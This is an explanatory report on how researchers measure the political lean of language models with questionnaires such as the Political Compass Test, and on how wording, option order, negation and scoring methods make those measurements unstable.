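# The stability of measured political leanings in language models

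## Political questionnaires for chatbots and the left-libertarian finding

The political lean of a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is the direction and size of its average answer on a political scale. Since early 2023 researchers have measured lean mostly by giving a model a political questionnaire written for people and scoring the answers as if a person had filled it in. Most have found that the answers roughly match those of someone on the economic left with libertarian views on social matters. Lean describes a model's outputs and does not imply that the model holds beliefs. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) goes further and argues that measured ideology depends on the interaction and should not be treated as a fixed property of the model.

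Between 8% and 40% of US adults have used AI for election information, depending on the survey, according to the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026). The US government now requires the models it buys to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", as the Office of Management and Budget put it in its memo *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). It also wants vendors to measure and disclose political bias, according to the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts*.

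### Why one question can get two answers

A user or researcher sends the model a piece of text, called a prompt. The model then calculates a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. The software picks one and adds it to the text, and the model repeats the calculation. A setting called the temperature, T, controls how often the software picks something other than the most likely option. Before each pick, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one.

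Suppose a model assigns a probability of 55% to "agree" and 45% to "disagree". At a temperature of 1, it answers "disagree" in about 45 runs out of 100. At 0.5 the number falls to about 40, and it approaches zero as the temperature does. A researcher who sets the temperature to zero therefore gets "agree" every time, or nearly, and can't tell from those answers how close the split was. *More human than human* (Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rodrigues, 2023) warns that some variation persists even at zero.

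Changing a question's wording, option order or language changes the probability of each answer, not just which answer is sampled. Answers from commercial chatbots can also vary for other reasons, as ChatGPT receives hidden instructions from its developer and can draw on a user's earlier conversations. The Algorithms+Elections Project asked every question twice under each memory setting because ChatGPT's answers can vary even when the same question is repeated.

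The kind of model answering also matters. A developer first trains a base model, whose only task is to continue text. Given the statement "The rich are too highly taxed", a base model might write a rebuttal, continue it as a newspaper column, or add three similar statements. Further training turns it into an instruction-tuned model, which follows requests and behaves as an assistant. *The political ideology of conversational AI* (Hartmann, Schwenzow and Witte, 2023) describes the three steps this took for ChatGPT. First, people wrote good answers to sample prompts, and OpenAI trained its GPT-3.5 model to imitate those answers. OpenAI then trained a second model to score answers by quality, and finally used those scores to adjust the first model.

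Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, note that some researchers see a base model as a role-player with many possible characters, which makes it odd to assign it one set of opinions. But instruction tuning gives a model default positions and behaviours, which is one reason to think it makes sense to ask about its political lean.

### The questionnaires

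The Political Compass Test (PCT), online since 2001, is the questionnaire that appears most often in this report. It consists of 62 one-sentence statements: 18 on personal social values, 14 on the economy, 12 on wider society, seven on one's country and the world, six on sex and five on religion. Examples include "The freer the market, the freer the people" and "Astrology accurately explains many things". For each statement, the respondent picks "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" or "strongly agree". There is no neutral option, so a respondent who sees merit in both sides must still choose one.

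A weighted sum turns the answers into two scores. The economic score runs from -10 (left) to +10 (right), and the social score runs from -10 (libertarian) to +10 (authoritarian). Both scores are negative in the left-libertarian quadrant.

Zero on these scales is the midpoint of the test, not the position of an average voter anywhere. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) advise reading the coordinates as relative positions within a framework that nobody has substantially revised since 2001. Critics have also faulted the PCT for possible bias and weak theoretical grounding, though Röttger and colleagues think the common alternatives seem worse. Several studies use a "political coordinates test" from a website that also hosts a personality quiz about Greek gods.

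Voting advice applications are public questionnaires that match a voter's views with the positions of the parties in one election. Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, which people used more than 21 million times during the 2021 federal election, had 38 statements that year, and its Dutch counterpart, StemWijzer, had 30. The voter marks each statement agree, neutral or disagree, and the program compares these answers with the parties' official answers to the same statements and reports a percentage match with each party. Unlike a PCT score, the result refers to parties whose positions anyone can look up, but a match with a German party means little outside Germany.

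### The headline studies

ChatGPT appeared on November 30, 2022, and Hartmann and colleagues released results in January 2023. They sent it 630 prompts. The first 130 were different statements (38 from Wahl-O-Mat, 30 from StemWijzer and 62 from the PCT), and the other 500 were five further rounds of the Wahl-O-Mat and PCT statements.

On Wahl-O-Mat, ChatGPT's answers best matched the Greens (72.4%), followed by the Socialists (67.1%), the Social Democrats (64.5%), the Liberals and the Conservatives (55.3% each), and the Nationalists (38.2%). The answers that Hartmann and colleagues list reproduce the Greens' score. ChatGPT gave the same answer as the Greens on 21 of the 38 statements, differed by half a step on 13 (one side neutral, the other not) and gave the opposite answer on four, including a general speed limit on motorways, which the Greens wanted and ChatGPT's answer rejected. Counting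 each half-step as half a point gives 27.5 out of 38. In the Dutch version, GroenLinks, the Greens' equivalent, also ranked first, with 47%.

The five further rounds reversed the order of the statements, made the prompts more polite, negated the statements, translated them into Spanish, or repeated the original prompts unchanged. The Greens came first every time, with a match of between 65.8% and 78.9%, though they tied with the Socialists in three of the five rounds. The lowest score came from the unchanged repeat. It differed from the main run's score by 6.6 points, which is more than the gap between the Greens and the Socialists in that run. The model's general political position looks stable here, but its closer match with the Greens than with the Socialists is much less so.

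The paper's comparison of ChatGPT with German voters deserves less weight. Hartmann and colleagues divided ChatGPT's match with each party by the sum of all six matches, then subtracted the party's share of the vote. This put the Socialists 13.7 percentage points above their election result. But a respondent who matched all six parties equally would get 16.7% for each, and would therefore appear to favour the Socialists by more than 11 points, because they had won only about 5% of the six-party vote.

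Motoki and colleagues put the PCT statements to ChatGPT 100 times, shuffling the order each time. According to the University of East Anglia, they used version 3.5 in spring 2023. They collected its default answers and the answers it gave when told to impersonate an average Democrat or an average Republican, then averaged the rounds and compared the answers statement by statement. The default answers had a correlation of 0.96 with the Democrat's and -0.12 with the Republican's, the latter statistically indistinguishable from zero. The correlation was also 0.97 with an impersonated Lula supporter in Brazil and 0.98 with an impersonated Labour supporter in Britain. As a check, they asked 62 questions with no political content, and the default answers matched both American personas about equally well.

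This design has the advantage of needing no scoring formula, but it also has limits. A correlation measures whether two sets of answers rise and fall together across the statements, so it would be just as high if the default answers were a much milder version of the Democrat's. It therefore provides evidence about the direction of the lean but little about its size. The comparison also depends on the model's own imitation of a Democrat or a Republican. When Motoki and colleagues had ChatGPT impersonate a member of the military, a group that leans Republican, the answers fitted the Democrat better. They took this as more evidence of bias, but it could equally mean that the impersonations are unreliable.

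Answers also varied enough across the 100 rounds that a single round could be misleading. The default answers to at least five statements ranged from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". When the researchers plotted each round on the compass, rounds with the same persona sometimes fell on opposite sides of an axis.

*The Political Preferences of LLMs* (Rozado, 2024), which appeared in February 2024, was the broadest of the early studies. Between December 2023 and January 2024, Rozado gave 11 political tests to 24 chat models, ten times each. Five base models also took the tests, but their answers were too incoherent to support any conclusion. On the PCT, the chat models averaged -3.69 on the economic axis and -4.19 on the social axis. The 95% interval for the economic average, -4.39 to -3.00, describes variation among the 24 models. It does not measure how far any one model's score would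 move if the researcher asked the questions differently.

Rozado varied the wording by drawing a random introduction and closing instruction for every question, and found that scores changed little from one retake to the next. This is limited evidence that scores are stable across wordings, because if each of 62 questions gets its own random wording, the effects of wording largely average out within every test. The retakes will then resemble one another even if a whole test in one fixed wording would have produced a different score.

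Most of the 11 tests placed the models left of centre. The clear exception was the Nolan Test, which rated most of them centrist. The models' libertarian leaning was less consistent than their left-wing leaning. On the Political Spectrum Quiz, they scored clearly to the left, but their position between authoritarian and libertarian did not differ significantly from neutral.

Researchers still find much the same with newer models. In spring 2026, Stephanie Brandl and colleagues gave several chatbots a Danish candidate test from the 2022 general election, and all of them scored at or to the left of the centre, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026).

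### Twelve studies, mostly of one model

The early consensus rested on a small, overlapping set of studies. Röttger and colleagues searched the literature in February 2024 and found 12 studies that had given the PCT to a language model, two of which reuse results from a third. Ten used forced-choice prompts, which told the model to pick one of the four options. Only three tested robustness in any way beyond repeating the same prompts. All 12 tested some version of GPT-3.5, and only five tested any other model. Eight did not report settings such as the temperature, and six of those had very likely asked each question once, with random sampling switched on.

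The review also lists each study's scores for GPT-3.5, with the economic score first. Hartmann and colleagues placed it at about (-7, -5), Motoki and colleagues at (-4, -4) and Rozado at (-5, -6). Shangbin Feng and colleagues, who let the model reply freely and then classified the replies, got (0, -4). Surendrabikram Thapa and colleagues translated the test into Bangla and got (2, 3), in the opposite quadrant. "GPT-3.5" covers several versions of the model, so part of this spread may reflect real differences between them. The rest comes from prompts, formats, languages and chance, and the list alone cannot show how much each contributed.

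### One score or many

Each of those positions is a point estimate, a single score with no statement of how far it would move under another reasonable way of asking. The alternative is to ask in many ways and report the whole distribution of scores. An invented example shows the difference. Two models take the same test in five wordings that mean the same thing, and these are their economic scores:

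| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Wording 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | -4.8 | -1.2 | -3.5 | -2.1 | -3.4 | -3.0 |
| Model B | -2.3 | -1.9 | -2.2 | -1.7 | -1.9 | -2.0 |

A team using wording 1 would report that A is strongly left-wing and B much less so, while a team using wording 2 would report mild leans for both, with B further left. Neither team would have made a mistake, and neither could tell from its own data that the other result was possible.

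The example also shows that the direction of a model's lean, the size of that lean and the ranking of the models are separate claims, which a single score combines. The direction is well supported here, since all ten scores are negative. The size is fairly well known for B but poorly known for A, which could be nearly centrist or firmly left. The ranking of the two models holds in four wordings and fails in one. If a new wording moved every model two points to the left, all the sizes would change but the ranking would not.

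When Debevc and colleagues averaged over 300 ways of asking, most of their eight models still came out left-libertarian, but the coordinates depended heavily on instructions, language and answer format. They add that a score near zero does not prove centrism, because random answers would also produce one. The ranking of models looks more fragile than either their general leaning or their coordinates. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri, 2026) compared five models in English, Spanish and French. Four or five of the ten pairs swapped order when the language changed from English to Spanish or French, although some of those pairs were already close together in English.

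## How answers become a political score

To compute a model's PCT score, a researcher works out how likely the model is to give each of the four answers to a statement, multiplies each probability by the answer's weight (the points it is worth), and adds up the results separately for the economic and social axes. The test's makers keep the weights private, so anyone who wants an official score has to submit 62 answers to the test's website, which returns a coordinate for each axis.

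### From probabilities to coordinates

Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, had open models write out their answers, tidied the text and submitted it to the test's website. They discarded any test with a missing answer, which left 2,693 of a planned 2,880.

Debevc and colleagues didn't have the model write anything in their main experiment. Their prompt lists the four options with a letter or number for each (the answer keys) and stops where the answer should begin. At that point the model assigns a raw score, z, to every possible next word fragment. The researchers keep only the scores of the four answer keys and convert them into probabilities that sum to one:

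$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1}+e^{z_2}+e^{z_3}+e^{z_4}}$$

The conversion involves no randomness because the software never samples an answer, but it also hides any tendency to refuse. If a model was about to write a refusal and gave the four keys a combined probability of only 2%, the formula would still scale that 2% up to 100%.

The expected coordinate on one axis is then

$$C = b + \sum_{q=1}^{62}\sum_{k=1}^{4} p_{q,k}\,w_{q,k}$$

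where p is the probability of answer k to statement q, w is the weight of that answer on the axis, and b is a constant. Take the statement that economic globalisation "should primarily serve humanity rather than the interests of transnational corporations", and suppose that the weights from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" are +0.55, +0.30, -0.30 and -0.55. (These weights are invented.) A model with probabilities of 5%, 15%, 50% and 30% gets 0.03 + 0.05 - 0.15 - 0.17, or about -0.24 points. The other statements add their own contributions in the same way. To combine several ways of asking, the researcher averages the coordinates, and averaging the probabilities first would give the same result.

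Scoring only the most likely answer can give a very different number from scoring the full probabilities. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) averaged the answer probabilities of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 over two option orders, then submitted the most probable answer to each of the 62 statements to the website. The model scored -8.38 on the economic axis and -8.10 on the social axis. If a model gave 60% to a left-wing "agree" and 40% to an equally right-wing "disagree" on every economic statement, counting only its top answers would place it five times as far left as its expected coordinate. Models that score -8 from top answers and -3 from probabilities may therefore be quite similar.

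### Recovering the weights

Debevc and colleagues worked out the weights by submitting 372 complete sets of random answers to the website and recording the coordinates it returned for each. They then fitted a linear model to find the weights that best reproduce those coordinates from the answers. There are 248 possible answers (62 statements with four options each), but only the differences between the weights of a statement's options matter. Adding 0.1 to the weights of all four options for one statement and subtracting 0.1 from the constant changes nobody's score. Each axis therefore has at most 187 unknown numbers (three differences per statement plus the constant), so a few hundred submissions were enough.

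The model was fitted on 322 of the answer sets and tested on the other 50. The typical error was 0.0034 points on the economic axis and 0.0033 on the social axis. The website rounds scores to two decimal places, which alone would produce an error of about 0.003, so the reconstruction is effectively exact.

| | Economic axis | Social axis |
|---|---|---|
| Statements that count | 18 | 43 |
| Average swing between the two extreme answers | 1.11 points | 0.47 points |
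| Smallest and largest swing | 0.75 and 1.38 | 0.36 and 0.57 |
| Variance of the score under random answering | 3.91 | 1.54 |

No statement counts toward both axes. The economic axis has 18 statements, fewer than the other axis, but each one moves the score more than twice as far. The total swing on either axis is about 20 points, the full distance from -10 to +10. The test lists only 14 statements under the heading of the economy, so at least four of the 18 must come from other topics.

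The statement that free markets need rules to stop predatory multinationals from forming monopolies counts toward neither axis. Debevc and colleagues checked this by hand on the website and got the same coordinates whichever option they chose.

*Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025) used an earlier reconstruction with slightly different counts, 17 economic and 45 social statements. It starts from constants of 0.38 and 2.41 and divides the economic weights by 8.0 and the social weights by 19.5, which also makes each economic answer count for more. Apart from the monopoly statement, the two versions place only one item on different axes.

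Because the economic score depends on a few heavily weighted items, it is noisier than the social score. The economic variance of 3.91 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2 points, and the social variance of 1.54 to about 1.2. If a model picked every answer at random, its average over many tests would be zero, but roughly three tests in ten would put it more than two points to the left or right on the economic axis. On the social axis, about one in ten would be that far from zero. A single sampled test with an economic score of -2 is therefore weak evidence of any lean.

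### Option order and answer keys

Language models often select an option for reasons unrelated to its content. Some tend to pick whichever option comes first, and some tend to pick a particular label, such as "A". On the Political Compass Test (PCT), such a tendency can produce a political score.

The simplest case is a model that always picks the first option, which in the usual order is "strongly disagree". Debevc and colleagues put it at about (0, +4.36), well into the authoritarian half of the compass, even though its answers don't depend on the statements. This score is due more to the balance of the statements than to the larger number of social ones, which is the explanation they give. Agreement is the left-wing answer to half of the 18 economic statements and the right-wing answer to the other half, so constant disagreement cancels out on the economic axis. The 43 social statements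 split 31 to 12, which leaves 19 unmatched. Each of these is worth about half of the 0.47-point swing, for a total of roughly 4.5 points.

The size of the effect therefore makes sense, but the published sign is probably wrong. Agreeing is the authoritarian answer to most of the social statements, such as those favouring a one-party state or "an eye for an eye". In Debevc and colleagues' chat experiment, an instruction that made models more willing to agree with a statement moved the social score in the authoritarian direction for all 12 model variants. If agreement raises the score, strongly disagreeing with every statement should give about -4.36, which is libertarian.

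This matters because most studies report a libertarian score. Gurgurov and colleagues found that all seven of their models chose the two "disagree" options slightly more often than the two "agree" options. That could reflect a general tendency to disagree, but it could equally reflect libertarian views, since a libertarian has to disagree with most of the test's statements. The count alone isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

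To remove the effect of order and keys, Debevc and colleagues use four versions of the answer list:

| Version | First line | Second line | Third line | Fourth line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A. Strongly disagree | B. Disagree | C. Agree | D. Strongly agree |
| Labels reversed | A. Strongly agree | B. Agree | C. Disagree | D. Strongly disagree |
| Keys reversed | D. Strongly disagree | C. Disagree | B. Agree | A. Strongly agree |
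| Both reversed | D. Strongly agree | C. Agree | B. Disagree | A. Strongly disagree |

A model that always picks the first line now answers "strongly disagree" in two versions and "strongly agree" in the other two. Its social scores, 4.36 points in each direction, average to zero. A model that always picks "A", or any other single line or key, also splits its answers evenly. Random answering already had an expected score of zero, so all of these strategies end up at the origin.

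Averaging makes a model that sometimes chooses by position look milder than its content-based answers are. If a model picks the first line regardless of content on half of the statements and would otherwise score -6, its corrected score is about -3. Averaging also does not correct for a model that favours the word "agree", because the word means the same thing wherever it appears in the list. A model that strongly agreed with everything would stay about 4.4 points off centre on the social axis in all four versions. Detecting this bias requires changing the statements, for instance by adding statements that say the opposite.

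### What a score near zero can mean

When every strategy of answering at random or by option position scores (0, 0), a score near that point is hard to interpret. The model may be moderate, mostly picking "agree" and "disagree" and leaning slightly each way. It may give strong answers that cancel out, such as strongly agreeing both that freer markets make freer people and that globalisation should serve humanity rather than corporations. Or it may not be responding to the statements at all.

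To tell these cases apart, Debevc and colleagues take the model's most probable answer to each statement. They calculate the share of these answers that are "strongly" one way or the other, and the share that point in the left or libertarian direction. Random answering gives 0.50 on both. On the social axis, they average the direction share separately over the 31 and the 12 statements, because a model that always gave the same answer could otherwise reach 0.72.

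Google's Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model tested, sits close to the origin even though most of its answers were not moderate. It picked a "strongly" option on 79% of economic and 78% of social statements, but only 50% of its economic answers pointed left and 50% of its social answers pointed libertarian. When told to be a centrist, the larger Gemma 3 27B gave milder answers but changed sides on few questions. Its share of "strongly" answers on the economic axis fell from 61% to 21%, while the share pointing left fell only from 71% to 64%.

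A direction share of 0.50 can come from noise or from firm views that cancel out, so it helps to test whether instructions can move a model's score. Gemma 3 12B's economic score was -2.73 by default, +6.94 when told to favour laissez-faire economics and -7.42 when told to be a Marxist. A model that only followed the layout of the options couldn't produce these shifts. The smallest models stayed near the origin whatever role they were given, which suggests that their central scores reflect a weak response to the statements rather than balanced opinions.

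### Criticism of the test, and the case for using it

Even when answers are scored perfectly, poorly designed statements make them less informative. In *Only a Little to the Left*, Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) argue that the PCT is not a scientific instrument. They compare it with the World Values Survey, a long-running academic survey, and note that there is little documentation of how the PCT's makers developed the statements, or how and on whom they pretested them. They also object to irrelevant statements, such as the one on astrology, and to loaded statements that steer people toward an answer, which survey methodologists advise against.

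The recovered weights illustrate the complaint about relevance. The monopoly statement, which concerns a standard question of economic policy, is the only one with no weight. Every other statement has a swing of at least 0.36 points, so a model's view of astrology affects its political score.

Loaded wording affects the size of a measured lean more than one might expect. Rejecting a statement earns points toward the libertarian or left-wing end even if the statement is so extreme that moderate conservatives also reject it. Defenders of the test reply that the slant is deliberate because the test is meant to show how strongly a person reacts. That is a reasonable way to distinguish between people, but it gives no reason to think that the midpoint is politically neutral.

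The test's age and differences between countries add to the problem. Debevc and colleagues point out that some issues that divided parties in 2001 may now have broad agreement, and that the test omits newer disputes. Because zero is only the test's midpoint, a model that scores -3 on the economic axis could be to the left of one country's voters and to the right of another's. The Political Compass, the website behind the test, rejects calls to "blow with prevailing political winds" and narrow its scale. A fixed scale does make scores from different years easier to compare.

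Kamal and colleagues question whether the test measures political views in models at all. They further trained four models on eight datasets, one political and one politically neutral for each of four kinds of task. The political datasets should have changed the scores more than the neutral ones, but they didn't. The social score of Meta's Llama 3 changed significantly after neutral training in all four tasks, and after political training in three. They argue that people would not change their answers after reading mathematical formulae.

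The experiment did not test people, and the advice against loaded wording exists because wording affects people's answers too. Still, if a model's score shifts after neutral training, something other than political content caused the shift. Further training may change how readily a model agrees with whatever it is shown, though the experiment didn't examine this. On a test with a 31-to-12 imbalance, that would look like a change in ideology.

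The main argument for keeping the PCT is that it is the same for everyone. Bernardelle and colleagues concede that a fixed-choice test can't capture the full range of political reasoning, but they value it as a "consistent and tractable basis for large-scale comparison". They also cite Rozado's finding that models lean in the same direction across many different tests, and they ask readers to treat their results only as positions on the PCT. Gurgurov and colleagues add that the test is widely used and exists in many languages. They took the statements in 14 languages from the official site and had to translate only the surrounding instructions.

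Comparing models' scores can remove the effect of some flaws in a test. A misplaced zero, for example, shifts every model's score by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the difference between two scores. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* reports that a fine-tuned version of GPT-4.1 labelled "Econ-Right" scored -4.00 on the economic axis, while the original scored -8.38. That move of more than four points to the right is informative even if the true centre is unknown.

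But answering habits that differ between models don't cancel out when their scores are compared. Suppose two models would both score -4 on the social axis, but one answers "strongly agree" to a random tenth of the statements. If agreement leans authoritarian, as it seems to, that model's expected score is about -3.2. Comparing the two on the same fixed test would then show a political difference, even though they differ only in how readily they agree with statements.

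## Rewording the questions

A researcher can reword a political question in three ways, each of which tests something different. One example of such a question is the PCT statement "Land shouldn't be a commodity to be bought and sold", where agreeing is the left-wing answer.

| Change | Example | Answer if only the content matters |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the instruction | "What is your view on..." instead of "What is your opinion on..." | Same |
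| Reword the statement | "Nobody should trade land like an ordinary good" | Same |
| Reverse the statement | "Land should be a commodity to be bought and sold" | Opposite |

The first two changes are paraphrases. A model that keeps its answer under both may still be agreeing with whatever it reads, and only a reversed statement can reveal that. (Translation also rewords a question, but it changes more than the words.)

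### Ten ways to ask for an opinion

Röttger and colleagues wrote ten versions of the question that introduces each PCT statement and kept everything else the same, including the four options and the instruction to pick one. They tested GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, a small open model, because these two gave the most usable answers when told to choose. They set the temperature to zero, so chance explains little of the variation.

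| Model | One wording | Another wording | Statements with contradictory answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | "How do you perceive...": (-1.5, -1.9) | "State your opinion...": (-3.2, -4.4) | 23 of 62 |
| Mistral 7B | "What is your perspective...": (-3.6, -5.2) | "How do you perceive...": (-6.0, -3.5) | 14 of 62 |

Each model moved about three points across the compass when the questions were reworded, which is more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's own 2020 chart. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts" but disagreed when asked for its "view".

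Both models stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant under all ten wordings, but the size of their lean varied. GPT-3.5's economic score more than doubled between the two wordings in the table. A researcher could not correct for a wording by adding a fixed amount to both models' scores, because "How do you perceive" put GPT-3.5 fairly near the centre and Mistral far to the left.

Repeating the same prompt many times doesn't reveal how much a model's answers depend on wording. In *Bias in the Mirror*, Rennard, Xypolopoulos and Vazirgiannis (2024) had models rate their agreement with Political Compass Test (PCT) statements from -10 to 10, asking each question 20 times. In one case the repeated answers had a standard deviation of 0.00, yet rewording the questions moved them by 2.19 points on average. Kamal and colleagues similarly found that generation settings such as temperature hardly affected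 PCT scores, while the prompt's phrasing affected them significantly.

### Hundreds of versions of a statement

Testing a statement in only ten wordings can easily miss an unstable answer. If 5% of the reasonable wordings flip a model's answer, a random sample of ten will include none of them about 60% of the time (0.95 to the tenth power). With a sample of 500, the chance of missing them all is practically zero.

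Haller, Vamvas and Jäger, in *Yes, no, maybe?* (2024), used 500 paraphrases of each PCT statement, 31,000 in all. GPT-3.5 wrote them, according to the study's code repository, ZurichNLP's *llm-response-stability*. Even models with high overall stability flipped their answers under some paraphrases, and each model's stability differed considerably between statements.

Haller and colleagues also found that models agreed more with statements that sounded positive. This could matter for the PCT, where several authoritarian statements are harsh, such as "an eye for an eye". A model that reacted to tone alone might reject them and look libertarian.

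In a second study from the same Zurich group, *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025) tried to make the answers more stable. They used a questionnaire from Smartvote, a Swiss voting advice application, and the answers of 192 candidates who won seats in the national parliament. They showed a model 60 questions with one politician's answers, then asked it to answer a further question with "yes" or "no". They repeated this for all the politicians and averaged the model's probability of "yes". The bias score is that average minus the share of politicians who said yes, so a model that averages 60% when 45% of politicians said yes scores +15 points.

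There were seven such target questions, each with 50 paraphrases. The table shows the standard deviation, in percentage points, of instruction-tuned models' bias scores across the paraphrases.

| Model | Question alone | After a politician's answers | After random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.3 | 16.2 | 16.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.7 | 14.5 | 17.4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 30.1 | 11.5 | 19.9 |
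| OLMo 7B | 37.4 | 11.7 | 11.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 25.2 | 21.7 | 21.5 |

The spread is very large when the prompt contains only the question. A standard deviation of 25 points means that a model averaging 50% "yes" would often be near 25% under one paraphrase and 75% under another. Adding examples reduced the spread for every model, but for three of the five, examples with random answers reduced it about as much as examples with real ones. Much of the benefit must come from seeing the format of the task rather than from learning about the politician.

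The method also makes the bias score a measure of how a model completes a Swiss politician's questionnaire, which may differ from how it answers a user who simply asks. Replacing the real answers with random ones reversed the sign of some scores. When the team sorted the scores into liberal and conservative, GPT-3.5 leaned mostly liberal, and no other model leaned mostly one way.

### Reversed statements and the habit of agreeing

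A reversed statement lets a researcher separate a model's politics from its readiness to agree. Let a be its agreement with a statement and b its agreement with the opposite statement, both on a scale where zero is neutral. Then

$$\text{habit} = \frac{a+b}{2}, \qquad \text{lean} = \frac{a-b}{2}$$

A model that agrees equally with both statements has a lean of zero. The calculation assumes that the statements are true opposites and that the habit of agreeing is equally strong for each.

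*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), a study of six models and that year's Swedish election, includes two propositions that are roughly opposed. One would introduce a third legal gender, and the other would repeal the country's Gender Recognition Act. Positive scores mean support for the proposition.

| | Third legal gender (a) | Repeal of the act (b) | Habit | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
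| Grok | -0.46 | +1.92 | 0.73 | -1.19 |
| Average of the other five models | +0.83 | +0.79 | 0.81 | 0.02 |

Grok and the other models had almost the same tendency to support any proposition they were given. Grok differed in its lean, which was clearly conservative here. A reader who saw only the second proposition might have concluded that all the models were conservative on gender. The propositions aren't exact opposites, and the study singled them out because the models diverged on them, so the results are weak evidence of Grok's overall position.

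Models also make mistakes when a statement is reversed. In *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026) rewrote 239 statements from voting advice applications in six ways. Two of the rewordings reversed the meaning, by adding "not" or by using an opposite such as "unable" for "able". The other four changed only the grammar, for example from active to passive. Four small open models, two from Google and two from the Chinese company Alibaba, rated each version 30 times on a seven-point scale.

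The team counted a flip when a model changed sides after a paraphrase or failed to change sides after a reversal. They included only pairs where each answer was clearly on one side or the other, a rule based on the reliability filter of Tanise Ceron and colleagues. Flip rates ranged from 0% to 27%, and reversals caused more flips than paraphrases did.

Such mistakes pull a political score towards zero. Suppose a model overlooks the reversal in a share f of the statements and gives its old answer. The scoring then counts those answers for the wrong side, so a score S becomes

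$$S_{\text{reversed}} = (1-2f)\,S$$

If f is 20%, a score of -5 becomes -3 without any change in the model's politics.

This may explain one of the earliest results. Röttger and colleagues point out that when Hartmann and colleagues negated the PCT statements, GPT-3.5 stayed left-libertarian but looked substantially more centrist. A habit of disagreeing could also have caused this shift, but only on the social axis, because the economic statements are balanced.

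### Thirty versions of 89 statements

Faulborn and colleagues combined all three kinds of change. They took 89 statements from the PCT and the World Values Survey and had GPT-4 write two more versions of each, one with the same meaning and one from the opposite political side. They paired every version with ten openings, ranging from "Give your opinion on the provided statement" to no instruction. They ran the resulting 30 prompts per statement three times on each of 11 models, which produced 88,110 responses.

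Most of the responses were free text, so a second model labelled them as agreeing, disagreeing, neutral or unrelated. The researchers discarded the responses on which this classifier was less than 90% confident, about a third of the data. On the rest, its labels closely matched those of human annotators.

Their bias index first treats left-wing and right-wing statements separately. For each side d, A, D and N are the numbers of answers that agree, disagree or are neutral:

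$$\text{Bias}_d = \frac{A_d-D_d}{A_d+D_d+N_d}, \qquad \text{Index} = \frac{\text{Bias}_{right}-\text{Bias}_{left}}{2}$$

The index runs from -1 (left) to +1 (right). If a model gives 100 answers on left-wing statements, agreeing in 70, disagreeing in 20 and staying neutral in 10, its left bias is (70 - 20)/100 = 0.5. If it gives 100 answers on right-wing statements, agreeing in 30, disagreeing in 60 and staying neutral in 10, its right bias is (30 - 60)/100 = -0.3. The index is then (-0.3 - 0.5)/2 = -0.4.

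A model that agrees with everything scores 0 on the index. The researchers swap "agree" and "disagree" for the reversed versions, so two of every three answers count as agreement and one as disagreement. The bias is 2/3 - 1/3 = 1/3 on both sides, and the index is (1/3 - 1/3)/2 = 0. On the PCT's social axis, by contrast, blanket agreement can look like a political position.

As with averaging over option orders, a habit of agreeing still makes a real lean look milder. If a model with an index of -1 starts agreeing automatically with half of the statements, its index becomes -0.5.

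The reversed statements are also not always strict opposites of the originals. One original statement praises a strong leader who can ignore parliament and elections, while its reversal calls it crucial to have a democratic leader who answers to voters. Many conservatives would reject the first and accept the second, and the index would count both answers as left-wing.

#### What the index showed

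No model was clearly on the right. GPT-3.5 leaned strongly left and GPT-4 was close to the centre. Even the most left-leaning models were only about halfway to the extreme. In all three open model families, Llama, Mistral and Falcon, the instruction-tuned versions were further left than the base versions. Model size made little difference among the tuned models.

The base models averaged near zero, but this is weak evidence that they are neutral. Faulborn and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by bootstrapping. They randomly resampled their data 10,000 times, recalculated the index each time and took the range containing the middle 95% of results. These ranges were much wider for base models, which often gave unrelated or unclear answers. The base version of Llama 2 7B scored moderately left with one opening ("Give your opinion...") and far right with another ("Please respond...").

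The tuned models, apart from GPT-3.5, were less sensitive to the opening. According to an abstract on the website of MCML, a machine-learning research centre in Munich, instruction tuning roughly halves the variance of answers. In the Swiss study, however, tuning went with more variation. After a politician's answers, the spread across paraphrases was 16.2 points for the tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B and only 4.6 for the base version. This is probably because base models divide their probability between "yes" and "no", so a new wording shifts it only a little, whereas tuned models put nearly all of it on one answer, so a flip changes the score a lot.

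The choice of questionnaire mattered too. The PCT made GPT-3.5 look considerably further left than the World Values Survey items did, and it exaggerated the cultural lean of several open models. Faulborn and colleagues compared the two questionnaires' rankings of the models using Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Tau was 0.71 for economics and 0.60 for culture. Of the 55 pairs among the 11 models, about eight changed order on economics and 11 on culture.

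They illustrate the difference with two answers from GPT-3.5. It agreed with the Political Compass Test statement that people who refuse work shouldn't expect society's support, and with the World Values Survey statement that government should do more to provide for everyone. They attribute this to framing. But the two views are compatible, and a model that tends to agree with statements would also have accepted both.

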